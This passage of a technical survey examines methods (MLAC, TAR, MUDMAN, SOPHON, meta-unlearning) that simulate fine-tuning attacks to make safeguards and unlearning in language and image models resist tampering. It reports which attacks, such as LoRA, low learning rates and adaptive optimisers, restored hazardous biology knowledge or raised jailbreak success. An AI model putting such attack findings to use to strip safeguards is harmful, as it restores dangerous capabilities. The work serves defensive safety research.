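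Averaging the outer loss over the run matters because an attacker can stop whenever the model is good enough. If the loss were computed only at step 16, a model that performed the harmful task well after five steps and badly after sixteen would count as safe. However, as Tamirisa and colleagues object, very high losses in the first few steps can keep the average high even when later losses are low.

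In the two-parameter example, the model with $b=5$ seemed resistant only because the simulated attack's steps were too large. MLAC avoids this problem by training the attacker's learning rate. An attack that overshoots has a high harmful loss, so step 6 lowers the rate until the attack works again. The defender then has to find resistance that does not depend on a badly chosen rate. However, the type of optimiser and the length of the attack are not trained this way and still come from the defender's own list.

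As in adversarial censoring, the loss on the desired task keeps the outer loop from ruining the whole encoder, but it does not protect abilities that the task doesn't use.

### Flipped labels

For a task with two possible answers, a model can have a high loss and still contain the information needed to answer correctly. Suppose a model gives the correct gender a probability of 1% for every biography. Its loss is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, far worse than the 0.69 of a model that always answers 50-50. But an attacker who reverses every answer gets a perfect classifier. Maximising the harmful loss in the outer loop therefore favours this model over the 50-50 model, which contains no information about gender.

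MLAC deals with this by correcting the attacker's answers in the best available way before it computes the loss. Let $z_k(x_i)$ be the pair of scores that the model gives to the two answers for example $x_i$ after $k$ inner steps, and $y_i$ the correct answer. The calibration step finds the matrix

$$W_k=\arg\max_{-1\le W\le 1}\ \sum_i \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W z_k(x_i)\big)_{y_i}$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the labels are flipped, a matrix with $-1$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere flips them back. The loss in the example drops from 4.6 to about 0.01, and flipping no longer helps the defender.

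The calibration also caps the harmful loss. The candidates always include the matrix of zeros, which gives both answers a probability of one half whatever the scores are, so the calibrated loss on the batch cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss reaches this cap only when no allowed matrix makes the scores more useful than a coin toss, which is close to what the defender wants.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) describes the same problem in adversarial censoring. With three possible labels, the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the first label the same probability, but only the second gives an adversary no information about the label. Roy and Boddeti solve this problem by training the encoder to make the adversary's predictions uniform, which does not require knowing the correct labels.

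In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, calibration improved blocking only slightly when averaged over all the inner-loop lengths they tried. One likely reason is that the inner loop already trains the harmful head. A head whose answers are all wrong produces a large gradient, so the simulated run can correct it.

### Blocking gender identification

The experiment uses online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected in *Bias in Bios* (2019) to study gender bias in classifiers that predict occupations. The dataset has 397,340 biographies of 18 to 194 tokens (words or pieces of words), each labeled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender, according to *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). Henderson and colleagues treated identifying the occupation as the desired task and identifying gender as the harmful one, after replacing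 the pronouns so that gender was not too easy to learn. They used BERT-tiny, a miniature version of the language model BERT, to save computation.

After 50,000 outer steps on the training biographies, the researchers attacked the model with 20, 50, 100 or 200 biographies from a separate part of the data. They ran 50 trials per attack, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and which layers to freeze. An automated search chose the settings that did best on the evaluation set, which was also used for the final score. A real attacker would not have that set, so this choice favours the attack. They repeated everything six times with different random seeds and samples.

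At all four sizes, the attacker's accuracy on gender was nearly the same with the MLAC model as with a randomly initialised one. Adversarial censoring had no apparent effect on accuracy after fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues also varied the length of the inner loop, using 0, 4 or 16 steps. Sixteen steps were enough to reduce the attacker's accuracy to about that of a random network, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

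The blocked model also identified occupations better than an ordinary BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples. Henderson and colleagues expected this, because MLAC had trained the model on that task for 50,000 steps. The result shows that one encoder can support the desired task while blocking the harmful one, but not that the model remains a good starting point for other harmless tasks, which is much of the reason to release a pretrained model. They left that question to later work.

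### What the inner steps contribute

The comparison of inner-loop lengths is the paper's most direct evidence that simulating the attack matters. With the same model, data and two tasks, blocking appeared only when the inner loop simulated enough fine-tuning steps.

A longer inner loop changes two things, though. It lets the defender account for how the encoder will move during fine-tuning, and it gives the adversary a better-trained head. The second effect could matter, since a fresh classifier in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments recovered information that the training adversary had missed. To separate the two effects, one could run sixteen inner steps that update only the head. If that blocked the task equally well, MLAC would be a stronger form of ordinary censoring, and the meta-gradient through the encoder would contribute little. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier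 weighting and several adversaries at once, and none of these removed all the information. This makes it less likely that a better head explains the whole result, but their networks and tasks were different.

The contrast between 16 simulated and 1,000 real steps is also less dramatic than it looks, because an attack of 1,000 steps with a batch size of 20 goes through the same 200 biographies a hundred times. The amount of data probably limits such an attack more than the number of steps does. Henderson and colleagues studied only attackers who are short of data, and did not measure how much extra computation MLAC would force on an attacker with plenty of it. The result therefore doesn't imply that a short simulation protects against long training on a large dataset.

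The attacker's biographies also came from the same collection as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues list several things still to test, including related but different datasets, larger models and other fine-tuning methods, such as adapter layers (small trainable modules added to a network).

### When the two tasks overlap

Gender and occupation are correlated in these biographies. About 93% of the dietitians have the same gender label, as do about 83% of the fashion and other models. Across thirteen of the occupations whose counts *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* lists, always guessing the more common gender overall would be right 59% of the time, while guessing the more common gender within each occupation would be right 67% of the time.

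A model that identifies occupations well reveals some information about gender, however well MLAC has blocked fine-tuning. An attacker could use the occupation head unchanged and look up which gender is more common in each predicted job. The search covered only fine-tuning settings, so it did not test this attack.

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if a representation is useful for its intended task, an adversary can always infer some other attribute from it, whichever technique produced the representation. That attribute need not be the one the defender wants to hide, so the theorem does not rule out blocking a particular task. It does mean that a defender cannot block everything except the desired task and has to name the harmful task in advance, as MLAC requires.

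### Larger models

A similar method has worked on image models. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop an image classifier from learning CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning with the first-order approximation and used losses whose gradients shrink as the model's error grows. After 5,000 fine-tuning steps, the protected classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers the attacker reset and trained. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and guessing gives 10%. The protection reduced accuracy on the original images from 99.6% to 96.2%. The main comparison used a single optimiser and learning rate instead of a search like Henderson and colleagues', although further tests varied both.

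Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON and MLAC to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and neither worked well. The model trained with their version of SOPHON scored 27.2% on general questions outside biology, which is barely above guessing and too low to be usable. Their version of MLAC raised the attacker's loss on hazardous text instead of on a two-way classification task. Training diverged under many settings until they capped the loss at about 11.8, the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. The table below shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, with the final column averaged over their fine-tuning attacks.

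| Hazardous subject | Other subjects, original model | Other subjects, with MLAC | Hazardous subject, original model | Hazardous subject, with MLAC | Hazardous subject, MLAC after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 49.1 | 70.5 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 26.6 | 35.1 |

The attacks recovered about half of the lost accuracy in biology and a fifth of it in chemistry. In cybersecurity the model scored 35.1% after the attacks, but this apparent partial resistance may reflect general damage. The model scored only 36.0% on everything else before any attack, and a model this badly damaged might do poorly on the hazardous questions after fine-tuning even if nothing specifically blocked relearning.

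These figures come from a competing method's paper, and the adaptation has no calibration step. The cap stops the loss from growing without limit, but it also means that a model that is confidently wrong about every token scores no worse than one that guesses at random. Calibration would penalise the confidently wrong model, but it added little in the original experiment, so it would probably not have made the adaptation work.

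## Keeping a safeguard after a simulated attack: TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues used the adapted version of MLAC as a baseline for Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method they released in 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They claimed it was the first method to make a safeguard in a large language model withstand a wide range of fine-tuning attacks. Later tests qualified this claim. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluations can easily make such defences look more durable than they are.

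Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but has only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They leave out anyone who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining, since that person could train a model without safeguards. They also don't train against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering.

### The initial safeguard

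TAR has two phases. The first installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers use a method they call Random Mapping. As a language model reads a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and updates it at every layer. Random Mapping gives each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its hidden states on hazardous text with these vectors:

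$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_h}\Big[1-\big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\,r(x)\big)\big|\Big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta;D_r)$$

$h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden states, $r(x)$ the random vectors and $D_h$ the hazardous text. The cosine is 1 or $-1$ when two vectors lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. The last term is the usual next-word loss on the retain set. If this training succeeded completely, each hidden state would depend only on its own token, and later layers would receive no information about the rest of the sentence.

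Random Mapping alone reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to chance. Fine-tuning attacks then brought it back up to 61.6% on average.

### The outer loop

The second phase starts from the safeguarded weights and runs for 750 outer steps. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a fine-tuning attack from a list and run it for 64 steps on a copy of the model.
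2. At several points along the run, measure a tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ on hazardous text that the attack did not train on.
3. Take the gradient of this loss at the attacked weights and, using the first-order approximation, treat it as a gradient for the original weights.
4. Compute the gradient of a retain loss at the original weights.
5. Update the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients and discard the copy.

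The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\theta_{G_0}$ denotes the weights at the end of the first phase. The retain loss therefore covers both the model's predictions on harmless text and its hidden states there, which it keeps close to their earlier values. In an earlier version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues removed the hidden-state term, and accuracy on questions outside biology fell from 54.9% to 49.6%.

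The list contains six simulated attacks for each hazardous subject, combining three choices of data with two learning rates, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$. In biology, the first choice is passages about cells from a large public text collection, and the second is a synthetic biology dataset. The third starts with harmless text and switches to the hazardous passages about two thirds of the way through, on average. For chemistry and cybersecurity, one of the three choices is only harmless text, because training on it can also bring back suppressed knowledge, as the Wikitext experiments of McKinney and colleagues showed.

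Tamirisa and colleagues added the switching attack to the biology list after such attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. Two test attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text raised accuracy to 58.7% without this addition, but to only 29.7% with it. Average accuracy over all test attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that defenders can patch weaknesses once they find them. But the results also show that the defence depends heavily on the list, so an attack that nobody thought to include may work as well as this one did before they added it.

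### What the simulation costs

Like MLAC, TAR has to cover attacks of many lengths. Tamirisa and colleagues run one attack of 64 steps and treat each point along it as the end of a shorter attack. This takes 64 inner steps per outer step, compared with 2,080 for running a separate attack of every length from 1 to 64. They measure the outer loss at only some of the 64 points, such as every fourth one, and use the same held-out batch each time to reduce noise. The shorter attacks are not independent, since each is the beginning of the next.

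TAR saves memory by adding each gradient to a running total as soon as it is computed, and by moving the outer optimiser's state off the GPUs during the simulated attack. Training used eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 750 simulated attacks took 48,000 inner steps in total, the same number as 96 real attacks of 500 steps each at the same batch size. The outer gradients required additional computation. The developer does this training once for each safeguard.

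Longer simulated attacks produced stronger safeguards. The researchers trained models with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each one with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text that the defence had never used. With longer inner loops, the attacker's loss was higher and stayed high for more steps. Henderson and colleagues had found the same trend with MLAC.

### Cross-entropy and entropy as outer losses

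MLAC raises the attacker's own loss, which for a language model is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$ for the correct next token. When Tamirisa and colleagues used this as the outer loss, the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few simulated steps but was low afterwards, so the defence delayed the attacker by only a few steps.

Averaging the loss over the run can make such a defence look good. Suppose the outer loop averages 16 measurements, and the loss is 160 at the first and 2 at each of the others. The average is 11.9, although the model has resisted almost none of the attack. A model that still guessed uniformly among Llama-3's 128,256 tokens at all 16 points would have resisted the whole attack, but its average would be slightly lower, at 11.76.

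The loss's lack of an upper limit can't fully explain this problem. Capping each measurement at 11.76 does lower the first model's average to 2.6, but the comparison that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted already used a capped cross-entropy, and the loss still rose only at the start of the run. The first-order approximation may also contribute, because it has the defender move the original weights up the gradient of the same loss that the attacker then descends. This raises the attacker's starting loss without necessarily slowing the descent.

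TAR therefore uses a different outer loss for hazardous knowledge. The attacker still lowers cross-entropy, but the defender raises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy reaches its maximum, again 11.76, only when every token is equally probable. In training, the entropy eventually came close to this maximum along the entire simulated run.

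At maximum entropy, the cross-entropy is also 11.76, because the correct token gets the same probability as every other token. But high cross-entropy does not imply high entropy. A model that puts 99.99% of its probability on one wrong token has a cross-entropy above 9 and an entropy close to zero. Maximising cross-entropy can therefore reward such a model, much as MLAC's uncalibrated loss rewarded flipped labels. MLAC's calibration step would be impractical here, since a matrix over this vocabulary would have about 16 billion entries.

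In both cases the outer loop raised the loss in a way that barely hindered the attacker. An optimiser makes whatever change most easily improves its objective, so a defender can't judge the defence from the outer loss alone. The researchers saw the problem here only when they plotted the attacker's loss at every step of the simulated run.

Maximising entropy without simulating attacks gives little resistance to fine-tuning. As a baseline, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to have high entropy on hazardous text at its current weights. Fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy in biology from 33.2% to 65.8%, while they raised the TAR model's from 28.1% to 35.2%. The two training procedures also differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the simulation matters a great deal.

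### Results on hazardous knowledge

For the final version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues retrained their models after finding hazardous text in the retain set. They attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24 ways each. They ran each attack for 500 steps with each of three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The last column shows LLMU, an older unlearning method that did best of the four baselines in the main comparison.

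| Hazardous subject | Other subjects, original model | Other subjects, with TAR | Hazardous subject, original model | Hazardous subject, with TAR | Hazardous subject, TAR after attacks | Hazardous subject, LLMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

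On average, the attacks recovered about a sixth of the lost accuracy in biology, a little over a fifth in cybersecurity and none in chemistry. But TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, while LLMU reduced it by about two points or less in each case.

The weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ controls this trade-off. With a weight of 1 instead of 4, the biology model scored 62.5% on other subjects and 39.9% on hazardous biology after the attacks. Raising the weight to 4 lowered accuracy on other subjects by 7.8 points and post-attack accuracy on hazardous biology by 4.7 points.

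A further test left out the initial safeguard and ran only the second phase. The resulting model scored 47.3% on hazardous biology before any attack but 35.5% after the attacks, so fine-tuning on biology text made it worse at biology. This follows from the objective, in which the tamper-resistance loss applies only to attacked weights and nothing directly lowers the harmful ability of the released model. The first phase supplies that. It seems to add little resistance of its own, since the complete method scored 35.2% after the attacks. (In the earlier version of the paper the difference was much larger, 46.9% against 31.3%.)

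### The attacks that succeeded

Tamirisa and colleagues write that TAR stayed near random chance for nearly all attacks. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy between about 24% and 30%. The other eight recovered much more:

| Attack on the biology model | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA), two learning rates | 68 and 62 |
| Learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, with and without a gradual start | 61 and 60 |
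| Learning rate that falls and resets repeatedly, two settings | 53 and 52 |
| Adadelta, another optimiser, two learning rates | 43 and 44 |

These eight attacks averaged about 55% and the other eighteen about 26%, so the overall average of 35.2% is not typical of either group. It also understates the risk, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. The best attack reached 68%, almost as high as the original model's 70.5%. It used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, which needs relatively little compute. None of the simulated attacks used LoRA.

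The attacks with the low learning rate resemble the two-parameter example, in which small steps retrained the model but large ones overshot. TAR had trained only against rates ten and twenty times higher. But the same low rate recovered little in chemistry (27% and 30%) or cybersecurity (25% and 26%). Overshooting may therefore explain part of the resistance in biology, but it can't explain how TAR works in general.

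The best attacks reached 38% in chemistry, where the original model scored 47.8%, and 36% in cybersecurity, where it scored 46.4%. Guessing gives 25%, so in both subjects the best attacks recovered more than half of the original model's advantage over guessing.

Twenty of the 26 biology attacks trained on the same collection of passages that TAR had used in its simulations. Two used hazardous biology text that TAR had not trained on, and both left accuracy at 24%. This is good evidence that the defence carries over to new data on the same subject. However, only the data was new in these two attacks, which used full fine-tuning at the learning rates TAR had trained against.

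### What happens to the attacked model

Tamirisa and colleagues also tracked the attacker's loss over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The loss fell to a normal level in fewer than 20 steps against LLMU, but never fell below 7 against TAR. A loss of 7 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 1,100 for the correct token. With TAR, entropy stayed near its maximum for roughly the first 200 steps, although the simulated attacks had covered only 64 steps.

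A model in this state can't write a sentence about biology. Wherever TAR kept accuracy low on hazardous questions after an attack, accuracy on other questions was low too. Preliminary experiments suggested that with most of the older methods, general ability survived the attack. In effect, TAR often works as a self-destruction defence, although its objective has no term for this. The retain loss applies only to the original weights, and the tamper-resistance loss requires only high entropy on hazardous text after the attack, so a model that collapses altogether under attack satisfies both.

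A score near 25% may therefore come from a model that fine-tuning has broken, rather than one that has lost the hazardous knowledge. The biology model that stayed at 25% under one learning rate reached 60% under a lower one, so much of its knowledge had probably survived.

Tamirisa and colleagues regard the collapse as acceptable, because they think it is up to the attacker to keep the model useful after tampering. They acknowledge that the collapse could also affect honest users whose data contains some hazardous material. To test harmless fine-tuning, they trained the protected models on economics texts. The biology model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry model improved by 4.2 points on economics without regaining any hazardous knowledge. This training used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$,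 so the results do not show whether harmless fine-tuning would work at the higher rates where hazardous fine-tuning ruined the biology model.

### Refusal

For refusal training, TAR takes its outer loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. High entropy would be a poor goal here because a model with maximum entropy would answer with random tokens. A developer wants the model to politely decline a harmful request, even after an attack.

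The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps on answers that human raters had rejected in a public dataset of conversations. The outer loop then takes a request $x$ with a refusal $y_r$ and a harmful answer $y_c$, and compares the attacked model's probabilities $p_{\theta'}$ with those of the original model, $p_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y_r\mid x)}{p_0(y_r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y_c\mid x)}{p_0(y_c\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

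The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss is low when the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the original model did. After 100 outer steps, the attacked copies preferred the refusal almost every time throughout the simulated run.

The real attacks did much better than the simulated ones. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the model for ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, using five combinations of settings. They then measured how often jailbreaks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded. The success rate averaged 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Three other defences ended between 74.5% and 84.8%, but two of them used different base models, so the comparison is less direct.

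Before any fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time against TAR, compared with 14.7% against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. But it reduced the success rate after fine-tuning by 8.6 percentage points.

One likely reason for the gap between simulation and test is that the real attacks used different conversations from the simulated ones. The preference loss may be another. It compares two prewritten answers, a refusal and a harmful answer, and a model can rank the refusal higher while still being likely to write a different harmful answer.

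## Unlearning against a simulated relearner

TAR simulates attacks so that the defence can account for what an attacker will do. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, give another reason to simulate them: unlearning may otherwise stall. They suspect that ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, and that backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, can no longer identify those parts. The parts are active again in a copy that has relearned the behaviour, so a gradient taken from the copy shows which weights to change.

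### The dormant-circuit hypothesis

Sondej and colleagues call the switched-off parts dormant circuits, a circuit being a group of weights that together carry out some computation. A single neuron in a feed-forward block shows how this could happen. The neuron sums its inputs $x$ with weights $w$, applies an activation function $\sigma$, and passes the result on through outgoing weights $v$. If $\delta$ is the gradient arriving from later layers, the gradients on the neuron's own weights are

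$$\nabla_v=\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\delta,\qquad \nabla_w=\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,(v\cdot\delta)\,x$$

With the common activation function ReLU, both $\sigma$ and its slope are zero whenever $w\cdot x$ is negative. An update on $x$ then changes neither $w$ nor $v$, whatever they still encode. With smoother activation functions, the gradients for $w$ and $v$ are small instead of exactly zero.

But an attacker also relies on backpropagation. If the defender unlearns by raising the same loss that the attacker lowers, their gradients at the same weights are opposites, so a neuron that gets no gradient from one gets none from the other. The attacker can still reach that neuron by first changing the other weights that keep it switched off. The defender pushes those weights the opposite way, which keeps the neuron off.

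In the two-parameter model, the parameter $b$ is dormant at $a=0$ because its gradient is zero. After one harmful step the gradient is nonzero, so the first-order approximation can find $b$ without second derivatives.

Sondej and colleagues did not test this hypothesis directly. They did not identify a circuit or check that unlearning switched it off and relearning switched the same one back on. Their main evidence is that removing the relearning copy usually made unlearning less robust. That would also happen if the copy helped for another reason, such as gradients at the attacked weights partly shrinking the harmful gradient, as the analysis by Nichol and colleagues implies.

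A second experiment comes closer. Sondej and colleagues computed the gradient on the forget set once, before any unlearning, and kept applying it without a relearning copy. This worked about as well as the full method at first, but later the stored gradient seemed out of date. The early success fits the hypothesis, since the circuits are still active in the original model, but it is weak evidence because most unlearning methods work well at the start.

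They also found that unlearning was most robust when they trained only the first matrix of each feed-forward block, or the gating matrix in newer designs. They suggest that only these matrices can switch neurons off, and that a switched-off neuron can't be updated, which prevents relearning. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because if it were generally true, attackers couldn't retrain dormant circuits. Perhaps some switched-off neurons are close to switching back on and others are far from it, but measuring this would require recording their activity.

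### How MUDMAN works

MUDMAN stands for Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization. It trains a main model and a relearning copy side by side, repeating these steps:

1. Every few rounds, replace the copy with a fresh copy of the main model.
2. Compute the main model's gradient on retain text, add it to a running average $\bar g_r$, and use this average to lower the retain loss.
3. Train the copy for one step on forget text, as an attacker would.
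4. Compute the gradient $g_u$ of an unlearning loss on the copy. This loss falls as the copy gets worse at the forget text.
5. Divide $g_u$ by its overall length.
6. Set every entry of $g_u$ to zero if its sign differs from that of the same entry in $\bar g_r$.
7. Update the main model with what remains.

With a step size $\eta$, the last three steps are

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\frac{g_{u,i}}{\lVert g_u\rVert}\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(g_{u,i})=\operatorname{sign}(\bar g_{r,i})\big]$$

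MUDMAN uses no second derivatives. Its approximation is even looser than TAR's because the main model keeps changing while the copy continues training from an older version of it, so the copy is not quite what an attack on the current weights would produce. In early experiments, interleaving the two models' updates in this way worked better than finishing a separate inner loop before each update to the main model. Using several adversaries worked no better than using one with the same total computation, though all the adversaries in that test were LoRA adapters.

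Step 6 is disruption masking, which Sondej and colleagues consider their main contribution and which addresses the collateral damage from unlearning. In Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a model trained to forget that the capital of France is Paris also forgot that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. Most unlearning methods try to repair such damage by training on the retain set. The mask is meant to prevent it by allowing a weight to change only in a direction that also lowers the retain loss.

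As an example, two weights might have an unlearning gradient of $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ and a retain gradient of $(0.1,\,0.2)$. A full unlearning step raises the retain loss by about $0.10\,\eta$. The mask blocks the second weight's update, so the step lowers the retain loss by $0.06\,\eta$. An older technique called A-GEM instead removes the part of the unlearning gradient that lies along the retain gradient, which leaves $(0.8,\,-0.4)$. Updating the first weight then lowers the retain loss by $0.08\,\eta$, and updating the second raises it by the same amount. Sondej and colleagues found that A-GEM helped, but less than the mask. The mask's protection holds only for small steps and only for abilities that the retain text exercises.

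Step 5 normalises the unlearning gradient because it shrinks as training goes on. In a test on a 14-million-parameter model, the loss on the forget text after relearning was 8.51 with normalisation and 4.80 without it. Two other ways of normalising gave about 7.6.

Besides the model, MUDMAN stores three copies of the matrices it trains. When it trains only the gating matrices, it needs less memory than ordinary training of the whole model. Each round takes five forward or backward passes.

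### Tests on language models

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. One task was to forget how to write Python while keeping the loss on Wikitext low. The other used Pile-Bio, a set of molecular biology texts, as the forget set and the rest of the collection it came from as the retain set. For each method, they ran an automated search over hundreds of settings. Every trial ended with the same relearning attack, and they rejected trials in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05.

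They also measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, using only the Llama model because the smaller ones score no better than chance. For this test, they allowed accuracy on MMLU, excluding its biology and health questions, to fall by at most one percentage point. Without unlearning, the model scored 43.5% after the relearning attack.

The headline result is that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%. If this refers to WMDP accuracy, it must be a relative figure, because 43.5% is only 18.5 points above guessing. In the comments on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, one reader found the WMDP results surprisingly weak. One of the researchers agreed that the drop in accuracy was "underwhelming" and blamed a lack of selectivity and the small overlap between Pile-Bio and WMDP.

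The comparison also used a simplified TAR, with a single training loop and without the initial safeguard, which had contributed little to the final TAR's resistance. The short training run may matter more than these simplifications. Each method had 480 forward and backward passes in the WMDP experiment, enough for 96 rounds of MUDMAN, whereas the original TAR ran 48,000 inner steps. The result shows that MUDMAN works better when training is short, but not which method would work better with much longer training.

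Removing the components one at a time gave mixed results:

| Component removed | Loss on forget text after relearning | WMDP accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption masking | Much less robust; the mask explains most of the gain over TAR | Much less robust; again most of the gain over TAR |
| Relearning copy | Usually less robust, but not for every model and task | Clearly less robust |
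| Normalisation | Usually less robust, but not for every model and task | Clearly less robust |

Avoiding damage to retained abilities therefore contributed more than simulating the attacker. In another experiment, which aimed to remove a tendency to give cruel answers, the relearning copy did not help at all. Sondej and colleagues suggest that such a tendency may be shallower than skills or knowledge.

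All these tests used a mild attack, plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. In the WMDP experiment it ran for 240 forward and backward passes, or about 120 updates. The search chose settings that resisted this attack. Sondej and colleagues also tried relearning with LoRA, but dropped it because the results varied too much to compare methods. LoRA was the attack that recovered the most from TAR's biology model, so the variation may have been a warning sign.

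The reader who had doubts about the WMDP results also argued that meta-learning methods tend to be weak against attacks they did not train on. The researcher replied that resistance had seemed fairly general, but he had not checked this rigorously. He had also had good results without meta-learning, by removing irrelevant representations from the activations before computing gradients. With a more targeted forget set, this reduced WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28%. Sondej and Yang later published a method of this kind in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025).

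### Image classifiers and generators

Researchers have also used simulated relearning on image models, where the reported drawbacks and failures are easier to compare. In the main test of SOPHON, the method by Deng and colleagues, fine-tuning with gradient descent and momentum for 20 passes over the data barely improved a protected classifier on CIFAR-10. Optimisers that adapt their step sizes raised accuracy much more when the attack ran for 50 passes. Accuracy reached 78.8% with Adadelta and 75.6% with Adam, while Adagrad averaged 49.8% with very large differences between runs.

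The defence's training had simulated Adam, but only for 50 updates at a time, while the long attack made about 12,500. Deng and colleagues point out that the attack used roughly ten times as much training as a network needs from scratch. Its result was still 10 to 13 percentage points better than training from scratch, so starting from the protected model did help an attacker willing to train that long. By the standard that Henderson and colleagues set for task blocking, the defence failed against this attacker.

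SOPHON's outer loss determines what the protected model does after an attack. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy grows with the error, so training the model to increase cross-entropy was unstable. Deng and colleagues tried two replacements. One is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and its gradient vanishes as $p$ approaches zero. The other pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes. It doesn't need labelled data, but it blocks every classification task on the restricted images, including harmless tasks.

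Deng and colleagues also protected a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model learns to do this by predicting the noise in corrupted images. The outer loss pushed these predictions towards zero on photographs of faces, so that the model would remove nothing. The squared error on faces started at 0.990, close to the value of 1 that a model gets by always predicting zero. After 20 passes of fine-tuning it was still 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. On the images that the model was supposed to keep, the error rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. They ran SOPHON on three GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

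### When relearning damages related concepts

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, work with Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models that generate images from text. They argue that a removed concept such as nudity returns easily because the model still knows related harmless ones, such as skin. Their method, meta-unlearning, therefore makes relearning damage those related concepts. After $K$ simulated steps of fine-tuning on the removed concept, it minimises

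$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}=-\mathcal{L}_f(\theta_K)-\zeta\big[\mathcal{L}_r(\theta_K)-\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\big]$$

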